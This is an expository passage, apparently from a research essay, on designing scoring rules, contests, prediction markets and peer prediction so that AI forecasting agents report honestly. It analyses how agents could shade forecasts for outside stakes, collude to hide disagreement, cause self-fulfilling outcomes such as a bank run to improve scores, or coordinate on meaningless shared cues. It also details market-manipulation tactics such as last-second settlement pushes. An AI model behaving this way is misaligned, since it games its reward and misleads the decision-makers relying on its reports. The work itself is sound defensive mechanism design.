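The honesty theorem assumes that the coordinator knows exactly what selection is worth to each agent. This is plausible when the coordinator provides the benefit, such as extra traffic or computing time, but much less so when an agent's operator has invested in a company that the forecast is about, or when training has given the model an unintended preference.

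Small errors in the amount deducted cause many wrong selections. Zhou and colleagues simulated agents whose true benefit was 5% higher or lower than the amount the coordinator deducted. With compensation and a Brier score, the share of queries with the correct selection fell from 100% to about 15%. With the displacement charge, it fell to 46.5%. The threshold formula explains the drop, because an uncompensated remainder of 0.05 makes crossing profitable for any agent within 22 points of the cutoff. If the agent must also pay a displacement charge for a place worth 1, only agents within about 5 points gain by crossing.

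Boutilier shows that a decision-maker who does not know the stake cannot guarantee honesty in general, but can limit the damage if the stake has a known upper bound. If the uncompensated part of the stake is at most 0.04, a Brier score with η at 1 keeps misreports within 20 percentage points. The decision-maker can do better with a scoring rule that penalizes errors most heavily near the probabilities where the decision would change, since a lie elsewhere does not alter the decision and so does less harm.

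A decision-maker can't put a bound on a stake they don't suspect. Asking the agent about its stake doesn't solve this, because an agent that would shade its forecast for gain could shade that answer too. If a model cares about an outcome because of its training, it is also unclear how to measure that stake in the same units as the payment.

### Prizes for the best forecaster

Many organizations pay only the forecaster with the best score. A company that tests several agents and deploys the most accurate one is in effect doing the same. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models forecasters who care about both their score and beating a rival. These forecasters typically do best by exaggerating their probabilities toward 0% or 100%.

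In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance, and a rival reports 90%. The first forecaster therefore believes an honest report has a 20% chance of winning, while any report above 90% has an 80% chance. The winner of the 2017 Kaggle contest modeled what the other contestants would submit, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

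No contest that picks its winner by a fixed rule can make honesty strictly best in every situation, as Witkowski and colleagues prove. Their remedy is a lottery. With n forecasters and a score of 1 minus the squared error, each forecaster wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

A forecaster's chance of winning now rises in proportion to their own score, so they maximize that chance by reporting what they believe. In the example, the first forecaster expects to win 50.5% of the time if they report their true belief of 80%, and 49.4% of the time if they report 95%.

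Those figures also show that the lottery favours accuracy only weakly. Frongillo and colleagues consider one perfect forecaster among many who are always wrong. With 100 forecasters, the perfect one wins the lottery for a given question 2% of the time, and each of the others wins about 1% of the time. If an organizer holds a lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries, the best forecaster needs a great many questions to stand out, because the advantage on each one is so small.

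Exaggeration can offset the underconfidence of a plain average, so it does not always make the aggregate worse. Witkowski and colleagues cite work by Lichtendahl and others in which the average of exaggerated forecasts was more accurate than the average of honest ones, under one model of how forecasters share information. Witkowski and colleagues add that better pooling methods consistently outperform the plain average and can take advantage of honest reports. Lichtendahl and Winkler also show how decision-makers can revise the reports of competitive forecasters if they know how much each forecaster cares about winning.

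### Agents that share their payments

Paying each agent separately for accuracy lets a group of agents profit without risk. *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) describes three experts who believe the chance of rain is 40%, 50% and 90%. Each receives 1 minus their squared error.

| Reports | Total payment if it rains | Total payment if it stays dry |
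|---|---|---|
| Honest: 40%, 50%, 90% | 2.38 | 1.78 |
| Coordinated: 60%, 60%, 60% | 2.52 | 1.92 |

The group earns 0.14 more whatever the weather, and can divide the profit so that everyone gains. The profit equals the sum of the squared distances between the beliefs and their average (0.04 + 0.01 + 0.09), so the agents gain most from hiding their disagreement when it is largest. Every strictly proper rule allows such a profit whenever the agents disagree. An operator who runs several agents and collects all their payments can take the profit without the agents having to make a deal.

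A plain average of the reports is 60% whether or not the agents coordinate. But coordination hides their disagreement, which a decision-maker needs to know about to correct an underconfident average. It also prevents the decision-maker from giving better agents more weight or building separate track records. The group can also use its profit to pay for manipulation. Any shared report between 54.6% and 63.7% pays the group at least as much as honesty would, whatever the outcome, so a group that wants a high forecast can raise the average by more than three points without losing money.

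For two experts, the decision-maker can prevent this by paying each one their own score minus the other's. The total is then always zero, and each expert still does best by being honest. With three or more experts, pairs and other subgroups could still collude against the rest. Neyman and Roughgarden solve this with a payment that has three terms for each of m experts:

own score − (m − 1)² × (score of the others' average report) + α × (the others' average probability for what happened)

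Here the score for a yes-or-no event is 1 minus twice the squared error, and α is a constant that is either negative or large enough. The first two terms make a group's total payment depend only on the average of its reports, so the three experts gain nothing by all reporting 60%. The third term makes a group that changes its average lose money under at least one outcome.

This rules out a sure profit but not an expected one. Suppose all three experts believe 50%. If they all report 100% instead, each expects to gain 1.5, which is three-quarters of the score's range. A cautious group might refuse the gamble, but an operator that only cares about average earnings over thousands of questions would take it. For such an operator, the new payment is worse than separate Brier scores, because it replaces an incentive to hide disagreement with an incentive to report certainty the experts don't have.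 Neyman and Roughgarden leave open whether any strictly proper payment avoids this problem.

A decision-maker who knows that one operator runs several agents can avoid both problems by paying the operator for a single pooled forecast. But finding out who runs which agents is difficult.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

The proof that the Brier score rewards honesty treats q as fixed. If publishing a forecast changes the chance of the event, the agent can also improve its score by making the event easier to predict. Let f(r) be the probability of the event after the agent reports r. The expected squared error is then

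(r − f(r))² + f(r)(1 − f(r))

The first term is small if the report is accurate, and the second is small if the event becomes nearly certain or nearly impossible. An agent may therefore accept a less accurate report if it makes the event more predictable.

Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if the forecast is high, and the chance of a run is

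f(r) = r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9)

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are self-fulfilling, meaning that each is exactly right once the newspaper publishes it. An honest AI could therefore publish 10%, with an expected squared error of 0.09. But an AI that cared only about its Brier score would announce that a run is certain, because this raises the true chance of a run to 94.6% and gives the lowest possible expected error, 0.054.

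Errors are smaller when forecasts have less influence on the outcome. If a forecast of 70% would be exactly right, and each additional 10 points in the forecast raise the true chance by 2 points, an agent gets its best expected Brier score by reporting about 77%, which makes the true chance about 71%. In simulations with five possible outcomes and randomly chosen influence, Oesterheld and colleagues found an average distance of 0.10 between the best-scoring report and the true probabilities.

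They also looked for a scoring rule that would solve the problem. For yes-or-no events, some rules keep the error as small as the decision-maker likes, provided the forecast's influence has a known limit. But these rules must reward accuracy exponentially more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained on one might be much less accurate near 50% than near 67%. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) offers a simple class of rules for yes-or-no events that removes the incentive to manipulate, in a model where the user can also carry out audits.

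Another approach changes how the agent learns. If a developer repeatedly trains a model to match the outcomes that followed its previous forecasts, and each update treats those outcomes as fixed, the model gets no reward for influencing them. Under suitable conditions, it settles on a self-fulfilling forecast. In the bank example, a model that starts below 60% ends at 10%, and one that starts above 60% ends at 90%. Both forecasts are honest, but the difference matters a great deal to depositors. A prediction market can have a similar effect, because a trader with little influence on the price has little reason to use it to manipulate the event.

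The decision-maker can also ask for a separate forecast for each action they might take, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) recommend in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. Suppose officials will impose social distancing if the forecast chance of a Covid wave exceeds 50%, and distancing always prevents the wave. Then no single forecast can be right. Officials can instead ask for one forecast with distancing and another without it. If the forecast affects the outcome only through the officials' choice, each of these conditional forecasts has a correct answer.

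Ordinary scoring rules don't guarantee honest forecasts, because the decision-maker sees only the outcome of the chosen action. Suppose an agent believes that project A has a 50% chance of success and project B a 10% chance, and that the decision-maker will choose whichever has the higher forecast. If the agent is honest, the decision-maker chooses A, and the agent's expected squared error is 0.25. If it reports 5% for A, the decision-maker chooses B, so the false forecast for A is never tested and the agent's expected squared error falls to 0.09.

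Boeken and colleagues show that the agent reports honestly if its payment combines a suitably scaled proper score with the decision-maker's benefit from the outcome, because the agent would then share the loss from steering the decision-maker toward B. Alternatively, the decision-maker can sometimes choose between the projects at random and pay more when an unlikely choice comes up, as Zhou and colleagues do with audits, but this means sometimes knowingly choosing the worse project. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes zero-sum competition between forecasters. If each of two agents receives its own score minus the other's, a more predictable outcome raises both scores equally, so neither agent profits from bringing it about.

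## Prediction markets and attempts to manipulate them

A prediction market rewards accuracy through bets instead of scoring each report separately. In the usual design, traders buy and sell shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a share sells for 60 cents, traders who think the chance is above 60% expect to profit by buying, and those who think it is lower expect to profit by selling. The price serves as the traders' combined estimate of the probability. A trader with a stake outside the market can spend money to distort the price. Nearly all the evidence on how well such manipulation works comes from markets with human traders.

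### How trades become a probability

On an exchange such as Polymarket, every buyer needs a seller, so a question that interests few people may have no useful price. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, proposed an automated trading partner that is always available. The market has a current probability p, and any trader may replace it with a new probability r. The trader then receives

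- b × ln(r/p) if the event happens
- b × ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) if it does not

where b sets the size of the stakes and a negative amount is a loss. In effect, each trader collects the logarithmic score of their own forecast and pays the score of the forecast they replaced.

Suppose b is $100, the market opens at 50%, and a trader who thinks the event has a 70% chance moves the price to 70%. The trader gains $33.65 if the event happens and loses $51.08 if it doesn't. This is the same as buying about 85 shares for $51.08. By the trader's belief, the expected profit is $8.23. It would be $6.07 if the trader stopped at 60% and $5.41 if they went on to 80%. A trader who cares only about the profit from this trade therefore does best by moving the price to their belief.

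When the next trader changes the price again, what they pay cancels the payment to the first trader. The sponsor therefore owes only the difference between the scores of the final and opening prices. If the market opens at 50%, the sponsor cannot lose more than b × ln 2, or $69.31, however many people trade.

Paying each agent a Brier score lets a group earn a sure profit by hiding its disagreement. Hanson's market also solves this problem. If one operator runs every trader in the market, their total payment depends only on the final price. An operator with no outside stake does best by moving the price to the agents' pooled belief.

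The logarithmic rule also keeps bets from changing unrelated forecasts. A bet that it will rain on Tuesday if it rains on Monday leaves the probability of rain on Monday unchanged. Hanson proves that, with three or more possible outcomes, no other market scoring rule has this property.

### What it costs to move the price

Suppose the traders' combined information supports a probability of 70%, and the price is 70%. A manipulator (a trader who moves the price to influence people who rely on it) pushes the price to 90%. The manipulator gains $25.13 if the event happens and loses $109.86 if it doesn't, for an expected loss of $15.37. A trader who then moves the price back to 70% takes the opposite side of that bet and expects to gain $15.37. The manipulator's losses pay for that gain, so the sponsor owes nothing extra.

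The push is still worthwhile for someone who would gain more than $15.37 from it, provided the price stays high until the decision. Doubling b doubles the cost of the push and the reward for undoing it, but it also doubles the sponsor's maximum loss.

Small pushes are harder to deter because the reward for correcting them shrinks roughly with the square of their size. If the right price is 50% and b is $100, a trader expects to earn $8.72 by undoing a 20-point push but only 50 cents by undoing a 5-point push. Few people would do much research for 50 cents, and without research they may not know whether 50% or 55% is right.

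### When manipulators make prices more accurate

Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, argue that manipulation can make a market's prices more accurate. They adapted Albert Kyle's model of trading to include a manipulator who wants the price to be near some target. If the other traders are unsure of the target, its average value has no effect on the price. Greater uncertainty about the target can make the price more accurate, because it makes informed trading more profitable and so leads more traders to become informed.

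Hanson's blog post *Rah Price Manipulators* explains that manipulators are essentially noise traders, whose trades have nothing to do with what a share is worth. Informed traders profit at their expense. In the earlier model of a manager who biases an earnings report, the manager's unknown motive made the report less informative. In a prediction market, however, traders who suspect a bias can research the question and make money by correcting the price.

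In a version of Kyle's model with several informed traders, the effect of manipulation depends heavily on who can respond to it. An asset has an uncertain value with a variance of 1, and some traders pay 0.09 to learn it exactly. A market maker sees only the total of all orders, some of them random, and sets the price to the best estimate of the value. With N informed traders, the price has a mean squared error of 1/(N + 1), and each informed trader expects to earn s/((N + 1)√N) before research costs, where s is the standard deviation of the random orders. If s is 0.5, two traders can profit from the research. An unpredictable manipulator then raises s to 1.

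| Situation | Informed traders | Mean squared error of the price |
|---|---|---|
| No manipulator | 2 | 0.33 |
| Everyone expects manipulation, and more traders do research | 4 | 0.20 |
| Everyone expects it, and the same two traders double their bets | 2 | 0.33 |
| Everyone expects it, but the two cannot bet more | 2 | 0.67 |
| Nobody expects it | 2 | 1.00 |

With an error of 1.00, using the market is no better than ignoring it. The argument that markets resist manipulation therefore depends on traders who can become informed, have enough capital to bet more, and know that manipulation is likely.

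Correcting a manipulated price also requires an outcome that arrives reasonably soon. If the right price is 60% and a manipulator holds it at 70%, a trader can pay 30 cents for a bet against the event that is worth 40 cents on average. The expected return of 33% is excellent if the bet resolves within a month, but it amounts to only 2.9% a year if the bet takes ten years, and the trader has a 60% chance of losing the whole stake.

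Sometimes the market itself prevents the outcome from being observed. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* considers organizations that run a market on each possible action and then choose an action based on the prices. Bets on rejected actions are void, so a manipulator can get the better action rejected by pushing down its price, without losing money. Traders who tried to hold the price up earn nothing either. An agent can manipulate a decision in the same way with conditional forecasts.

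### Laboratory markets

Experimenters can tell whether a market price is right because they know what information they gave the traders. In an experiment by Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006), an asset paid one of three amounts. Half the traders were told one of the two amounts it would not pay and half were told the other, so together they knew the answer. Some traders earned a bonus that rose with the median price. According to the summary in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011), the rest knew the direction of this bias and allowed for it, and the manipulation had no effect.

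In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues added observers who saw only the market and had to forecast the asset's value. The experimenters rewarded some traders for misleading the observers. These traders tried to move prices, but Deck and colleagues report that the observers' forecasts were no less accurate.

In both experiments, trading losses reduced the manipulators' earnings, and each manipulator would have preferred to let the others bear the cost. Deck and colleagues removed these restraints. In each round, eight traders received private hints about whether a share would pay 100 or 0, and the hints were right two-thirds of the time. A manipulator knew the answer and had a third of the market's cash. The manipulator's pay depended only on how much money forecasters, who watched the market without trading, put on the wrong outcome.

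This time prices stopped reflecting the hints. The correlation between a round's average price and the probability implied by all eight hints was 0.69 in ordinary markets, 0.59 in markets where traders had more cash, and 0.02 in the session with manipulators.

However, four of that session's 20 rounds had no active manipulator, and prices were just as uninformative in those. The hints implied probabilities ranging from 6% to 98.5%, while the average price stayed between 56 and 63. So the manipulators' trades can't be the whole explanation. The traders knew that a manipulator might be present, which may have made them cautious. Each condition also had only one group of eight, so this group may have been worse at trading than the others.

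Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2022), in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, found that managers relied too little on market prices when they suspected manipulation, and so chose worse policies even when nobody had manipulated the market.

Manipulators can make money. Deck and colleagues describe an experiment by Veiga and Vorsatz (2010) with a robot trader that had no information and always bought early and sold late. The robot made a profit, while both informed and uninformed human traders lost money. It raised average prices when the asset's value was low and some traders knew this, but it had no significant effect on the final price.

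### Racetracks and elections

Field experiments use real events instead of hints from the experimenter. At a racetrack, the economist Colin Camerer placed large bets on particular horses and canceled them about 12 minutes later. The final odds on these horses were almost the same as the odds on similar horses he had not bet on. Because he took his money back, the odds could stay distorted only if other bettors had followed him, and apparently they had not. The experiment is weak evidence about manipulators who leave their money in.

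In *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, Rhode and Strumpf (2006) report a test on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange, before the 2000 US presidential election. Eleven times, one of them traded for or against a candidate, choosing the side by a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index. The trades totaled $3,116, about 2% of the market's total volume, and moved the contract's price by an average of 4% within half an hour. Half of the effect disappeared within two hours and all of it within twelve.

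Prices corrected more slowly in some conditions. Trades in the second half of the experiment moved prices by 8%, and the effect took about a day to wear off. The same was true of simultaneous trades in two linked markets, one on the winner and one on vote shares. A trader with real news would want to trade in both markets, so other traders had more reason to take these price changes seriously.

Rhode and Strumpf also studied real attacks. On October 15, 2004, one investor's sales drove the price of a contract on George W. Bush's re-election from 54 to 10 in a few minutes on the exchange TradeSports. The price returned to its normal range within minutes of the attack's end. The attack cost roughly a tenth as much as a full-page advertisement in the *Wall Street Journal*, which covered the episode. If the investor wanted publicity for Bush's opponent, the attack may have worked even though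 the price recovered.

Older evidence comes from New York, where people bet openly on elections between 1880 and 1944. In 1916, bettors wagered more than twice what the campaigns spent. Rhode and Strumpf found 19 newspaper accusations of outright manipulation and compared the odds before and after. In presidential races, alleged manipulation by Democrats raised the Democrat's price by about 12 points, but most of that increase disappeared within days. When Rhode and Strumpf included state and city races, the price was still above its earlier range after five days. They could not tell which accusations were true, or whether some of the changes reflected real news.

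A manipulator with enough money can keep buying. Rothschild and Sethi (2015), in *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, analyzed every trade in the 2012 presidential market on the Intrade exchange. One trader placed over a third of all the money bet on Mitt Romney to win and lost $6.9 million. The trader kept large standing offers to buy Romney shares and sell Obama shares, so others could trade against them without moving the price.

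On election day, Intrade's price hardly moved for several hours while the price on the rival exchange Betfair moved sharply. The trader withdrew the offers as voting ended in Colorado, and Intrade's price immediately converged on Betfair's. Rothschild and Sethi did not know who the trader was, but they think the most plausible motive was to support donations, morale and turnout. The trader's loss fits the theory that manipulators pay for their influence. But other traders had to deposit enough cash to cover their worst possible loss, and they did not bring enough to overcome the offers in time. A decision-maker who compared the two exchanges would have noticed the problem.

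### Small pushes on 817 markets

The largest field experiment found much more lasting effects. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, used Manifold, a platform where anyone can create a market and where traders bet a play currency that they could convert into charitable donations at the time. Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly assigned 817 markets to receive one bet that raised the price by 5 percentage points, one that lowered it by 5 points, or no bet. They then compared the average prices in the markets they had pushed up with those in the markets they had pushed down, adjusting for the prices before the bets.

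| Time after the bet | Gap between the two groups (points) | Share of the gap undone |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 | 0% |
| 7 days | 7.5 | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 | 44% |

The estimate at 60 days has a standard error of 1.35 points, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but it is very unlikely to be zero. Some markets had resolved by then, and among those still open, the gap was 5.9 points.

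The average market had only 27 traders at the time of the bet, and Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any that would have cost more than about $2 to move. Markets with more activity recovered faster. Traders undid 51% of the gap within a week in markets with more trading during the previous day, compared with 19% in the others. They undid 33% in markets with many traders and 17% in markets with few. Where the forecasting site Metaculus had a forecast for the same question, they undid 47%, compared with 23% elsewhere. Only the difference for recent trading is statistically significant at the 5% level, and busy markets may differ from quiet ones in other ways. The bets still had a clear effect in the quarter of markets with the most traders, where 63% of the gap remained after a week.

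A lack of financial incentives doesn't explain the result. In a follow-up, Rasooly and Rozzi moved prices by 4 points in 110 Manifold markets that used a currency convertible into dollars. Prices recovered somewhat faster than in the full original sample, but the markets the researchers had pushed up still had higher average prices on every day measured. Among markets with trading in the previous 24 hours, the recoveries were similar, at 43% in the dollar markets and 51% in the original ones.

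Manifold's prices were well calibrated overall, but overall calibration would not reveal a shift on one question. A week after a push in one direction, the price had shifted by less than 4 points on average. A shift of that size could still matter to someone who acts only when the price is above a fixed threshold.

### Why some prices recover and others do not

Rasooly and Rozzi's theoretical model suggests one reason why traders may only partly reverse a manipulated price change. They simulated 11 cautious traders whose beliefs were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, with an initial price of 50%. After an outsider raised the price to 55%, the traders' new bets moved it only about 40% of the way back. The traders were unwilling to risk enough money to reverse the increase completely, even though none of them thought it had made the price more accurate.

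A manipulated price can also fail to recover fully because traders learn from it. If they treat an increase as a sign that someone knows something, they raise their own estimates. In the extreme case where they adopt the current price as their belief, the price does not recover at all. Prices recover better when traders already agree on the answer or can find it elsewhere.

These mechanisms explain much of the disagreement between the studies. Presidential markets have many traders, constant news and, in recent decades, polls. Racetrack bettors probably agree more about a horse's chances than Manifold users do about an unusual political question. The size of the push also matters. Traders could make a large and obvious profit by reversing the 44-point fall in Bush's price, but very little by reversing a 5-point push on Manifold, which produced a price that still looked reasonable.

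The studies also differ in how small an effect they could detect. Rhode and Strumpf had only 11 trades in two linked markets, so ordinary price changes could easily have soon hidden a small lasting effect. Rasooly and Rozzi averaged over hundreds of separate markets, which cancels much of this noise. I think their result is the better guide for a decision-maker who creates many small markets on specialized questions, while the election studies are a better guide to a few famous markets.

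However, large markets attract larger bets. In *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026) simulated an election market with a very rich trader whose estimate was biased. The trader moved the price in proportion to their share of the market's capital and the size of their bias. The distortion lasted longer when other traders followed the price or were slow to change their minds.

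In each round of the simulation, a trader's new estimate is a weighted average of fresh information and the trader's previous estimate. After five rounds, an initial error of 10 points shrinks to 0.02 points if the previous estimate has a weight of 0.3, but only to 5.9 points if the weight is 0.9. The simulation may make markets look too resilient, because every trader receives new information about the true state of the election in every round. On most real questions, such information is much rarer.

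### Moving the outcome

A manipulator can also change the event itself. Suppose a market gives a 10% chance that a company will delay a product, and an employee can cause a delay. With b at $100, the employee earns $229 by moving the price to 99% and then delaying the product. Informed traders cannot profit by moving the price back, because it is accurate. But the market has paid someone to cause the delay, much as a scoring rule can reward an AI for a forecast that causes a bank run.

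Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, found strong signs of outcome manipulation on Polymarket. On February 12, 2026, the exchange launched a contract that pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin is at least as high at the end of a five-minute period as at the start. A trader who has bet on a rise can buy Bitcoin in the last few seconds to push its price above the starting level. The trader may lose a little on the Bitcoin but gain much more on the contract.

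Polymarket settled the contract using an average of prices from many exchanges. Dai and colleagues measured trading on Binance, the largest of them, whose price stays very close to that average. After the launch, the imbalance between buying and selling in the last ten seconds of each period rose by about 50%. The rise was 3.9 times as large in periods when the contract was priced near 50% as in other periods. A small price change could decide the result in those close periods, and about a quarter of the final price movement reversed within ten seconds. If traders had been responding to real news, the price should have stayed at its new level.

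Dai and colleagues then classified the 10% of periods with the most unusual late trading as manipulated. When the late trading went against a side that the market had given a 90% to 100% chance of winning, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal periods. Some of this difference would exist even without manipulation, because a burst of buying or selling moves the Bitcoin price whatever its motive.

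The study also identified 821 accounts as likely manipulators because of their profits in the periods it had classified as manipulated. These accounts made $8.2 million in those periods over two months, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. Some accounts selected this way will have been merely lucky, so the $8.2 million is an uncertain estimate of what manipulators made.

A rule change on August 14 provides better evidence. Polymarket began settling the contract on the average price over the last 60 seconds, so a ten-second push had only a sixth of its former effect. The unusual trading largely disappeared, and the late pushes that remained no longer produced extra upsets. Accounts that had made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change made $8,000 in the 79 days after. Accounts that had only been lucky would also have stopped winning, but luck doesn't explain why the trading pattern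 largely disappeared.

A longer horizon also helped. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract settled by the same rule as the original five-minute one, but trading around its close rose by only about 7%, with no detectable effect on the Bitcoin price. More ordinary trading takes place in fifteen minutes, so the price is less often close enough to the starting level for a small push to decide the result. Someone who asks AI agents to forecast a number the agents can influence could likewise ask for its average over a longer period.

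### Trading on inside knowledge

Unlike a manipulator, an insider who knows the answer makes the market's forecast more accurate. In a market that opens at 50% with b at $100, someone who knows that the event will happen earns $68.31 by moving the price to 99%. A decision-maker who wants the best forecast benefits, even if the insider broke a law or a promise by trading.

On an exchange that matches buyers with sellers, whoever trades with an insider loses money. If this happens often, people without inside knowledge may stop trading, including those who would have done useful research on other questions. In Hanson's market, the sponsor covers much of this loss, but if an insider trades first, a researcher has nothing left to earn.

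Inside knowledge makes a market price more accurate only if the trader who has it wants to profit by trading on it. The manipulators in Deck and colleagues' experiment knew the answer for certain, but they used it to push the price the wrong way because they earned money only from the forecasters' mistakes.

Observers often cannot tell these motives apart while the market is open. Smart and colleagues cite a French trader whose $45 million bet on Donald Trump in 2024 temporarily raised Trump's price on Polymarket. Trump won, but one result is not enough to tell whether the trader had good information or was a partisan who got lucky. A decision-maker can check whether other exchanges or independent forecasts have moved too. If they haven't, the price may reflect either information that others lack or only one trader's money.

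## Peer prediction: scoring agents against each other when no outcome arrives

Accuracy payments and prediction markets both need an outcome, and for some questions none arrives in time. Peer prediction instead pays each agent according to how well its report predicts other agents' reports. The method relies on the truth being what the agents have most in common. If they share something else, it can pay them to report that instead.

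### Scoring a report by what it predicts

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005). An agent reports only what it observed. The designer, who must know how the agents' observations are related, uses that report to compute a forecast of another agent's report. A proper scoring rule then scores the forecast against what the other agent actually reported, which takes the place of the outcome.

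Suppose two agents answer yes-or-no questions. Half of the true answers are "yes", and each agent is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Both are right on 64% of questions and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. An agent that says "yes" is scored as if it had forecast a 68% chance that the other agent will also say "yes". If both are honest, the expected squared error is 0.218. If one agent reports the opposite of what it found, its implied forecast is 32% when it should be 68%, and its expected error rises to 0.347. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither agent gains by changing only its own behaviour.

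But the agents are also in equilibrium if both always say "yes". The outcome forecast at 68% then always occurs, and the error falls to 0.102, less than half the error under honest reporting. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, cite a proof that agents who always give the same answer can earn a higher reward than honest agents under the original method and some of its successors.

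### Paying for agreement beyond chance

Dasgupta and Ghosh solve this problem by using several questions. An agent gains 1 point if its answer to a shared question matches another agent's. It loses 1 point if its answer to a second question matches the other agent's answer to a third, unrelated question. Agents that always say "yes" match in both comparisons, so they score zero. The agents must not know which questions the rule will use for the reward and which for the penalty.

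The table gives the expected payment per shared question for the two agents above.

| Behaviour | Agreement on the same question | Agreement across questions | Payment to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Both always say "yes" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One honest, one answers at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| One honest, one reverses every answer | 0.32 | 0.50 | −0.18 |
| Both reverse every answer | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
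| Both follow the same irrelevant 50/50 cue | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The cue could be anything that both agents can see, such as whether the question contains an even number of letters. It carries no information about the answer, yet agents that follow it score almost three times as high as agents that report honestly, because the rule rewards any information the agents share.

When two agents both say "yes", the probability that "yes" is correct is 94% if they are honest but 50% if they are following the cue. A decision-maker can be badly misled, because the reports on that question are not enough to tell which case applies.

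For honest agents that are right with probabilities p and q, on questions where a share b of the true answers is "yes", the expected payment is

2(2p − 1)(2q − 1)b(1 − b)

Dasgupta and Ghosh's printed formula for equally accurate agents omits a factor of 2, which does not change which behaviour earns the most. An agent that raises its accuracy from 80% to 90% while its partner stays at 80% earns 0.24 instead of 0.18, so the rule rewards effort. But if only 5% of the correct answers are "yes", two agents with 80% accuracy earn just 0.034 each, so forecasts of rare events would need much larger rewards to give the same incentive.

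Under this formula, an agent has no reason to provide information that only it has. If its peers are guessing, q is 0.5 and the payment is zero, however accurate the agent is. By contrast, two copies of one model that always give the same answer would each earn 0.50 on balanced questions, although the second copy adds no information.

An honest report under this rule also doesn't give the agent's probability that its answer is correct. If the correct answer is "yes" for 5% of questions and an agent with 80% accuracy sees evidence for "yes", it should assign "yes" a probability of only 17%, but the rule still rewards it for answering "yes". To turn such answers into a probability, the decision-maker needs to know the base rate and each agent's accuracy.

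### More than two answers

With more than two possible answers, paying only for exact agreement can reward misreporting. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, give the example of graders who mark essays from one to five. A grader who thinks an essay deserves a one will often have a partner who thinks it deserves a two. If both graders report "one" whether they think the essay deserves a one or a two, they agree more often and earn more.

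Their Correlated Agreement rule counts two answers as matching if they occur together more often than chance would predict. For answers i and j, let

Δ(i, j) = P(i and j) − P(i)P(j)

where P(i and j) is the probability that one honest agent observes i and the other observes j on the same question. The score for a pair of reports is 1 if Δ is positive and 0 otherwise. Honest agents then earn the sum of all the positive values of Δ. Any other way of reporting replaces some of these with zeros or adds negative values, so it cannot earn more. An agent that ignores the question earns nothing because every row of Δ sums to zero.

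The designer need not know Δ in advance. One version of the rule splits the questions in half and uses the reports on each half to decide which pairs count as matching on the other. With enough questions, agents gain almost nothing by distorting this step, because honest reporting with the correct pairs gives the highest possible score.

The simple rule makes honesty the highest-scoring strategy only if seeing one answer makes every other answer less likely from a peer. In practice, seeing one answer often makes neighbouring answers more likely too. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses and found that the condition held for about a third of the grading questions with three options and none of those with more.

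The Correlated Agreement rule deters agents from ignoring the question, but it may not deter a small, steady exaggeration in their forecasts. The rule gives two answers the same score if they match the same set of peer answers. Suppose agents report probabilities rounded to 20%, 60% or 70%, and reports of 60% and 70% tend to occur together. An agent that believes 60% can then report 70% without lowering its score.

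### Why no rule can exclude shared cues

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) proved in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that the cue problem affects every rule that, like Dasgupta and Ghosh's, uses only the agents' reports and does not rely on knowing how their observations are related.

The proof swaps the roles of the truth and the cue. Suppose a rule gives higher scores to honest reports about essay quality than to reports based on essay length. In some other setting, quality and length have each other's statistical patterns. The rule uses only the reports, so in that setting it gives higher scores to reports based on length. If judging quality also takes effort and noticing length does not, there are settings in which every agent strictly prefers to report length.

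Shnayder and colleagues accept this objection and add a condition: honesty is safe when the intended observations produce a higher payment than any other feature the agents could use. In the yes-or-no example, the highest possible payment is 0.50, which honest agents reach only if they never disagree. Agents that make independent errors therefore always earn less than they would by reporting a shared, balanced cue.

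Agents may or may not find such cues in practice. Gao and colleagues describe some experiments in which people reported truthfully and another in which they colluded on uninformative answers. Language models may coordinate more easily than people, since copies of one model read the same text and tend to reason alike. A model trained on the payment could also come to rely on a cue without planning to.

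### Outside stakes

Peer prediction assumes that agents care only about the payment. Shnayder and colleagues explicitly exclude the case of a reviewer who misreports a restaurant's quality to bring it more business.

An agent with an outside stake can still do better by telling the truth if its peers are honest. In the yes-or-no example, an agent that finds evidence for "no" but says "yes" lowers its chance of agreement from 68% to 32%. This reduces its expected score by 0.36, so it lies only if it gains more than that from its outside stake. Under a Brier score on the same scale, an agent would lose the same amount by reporting 80% instead of 20%.

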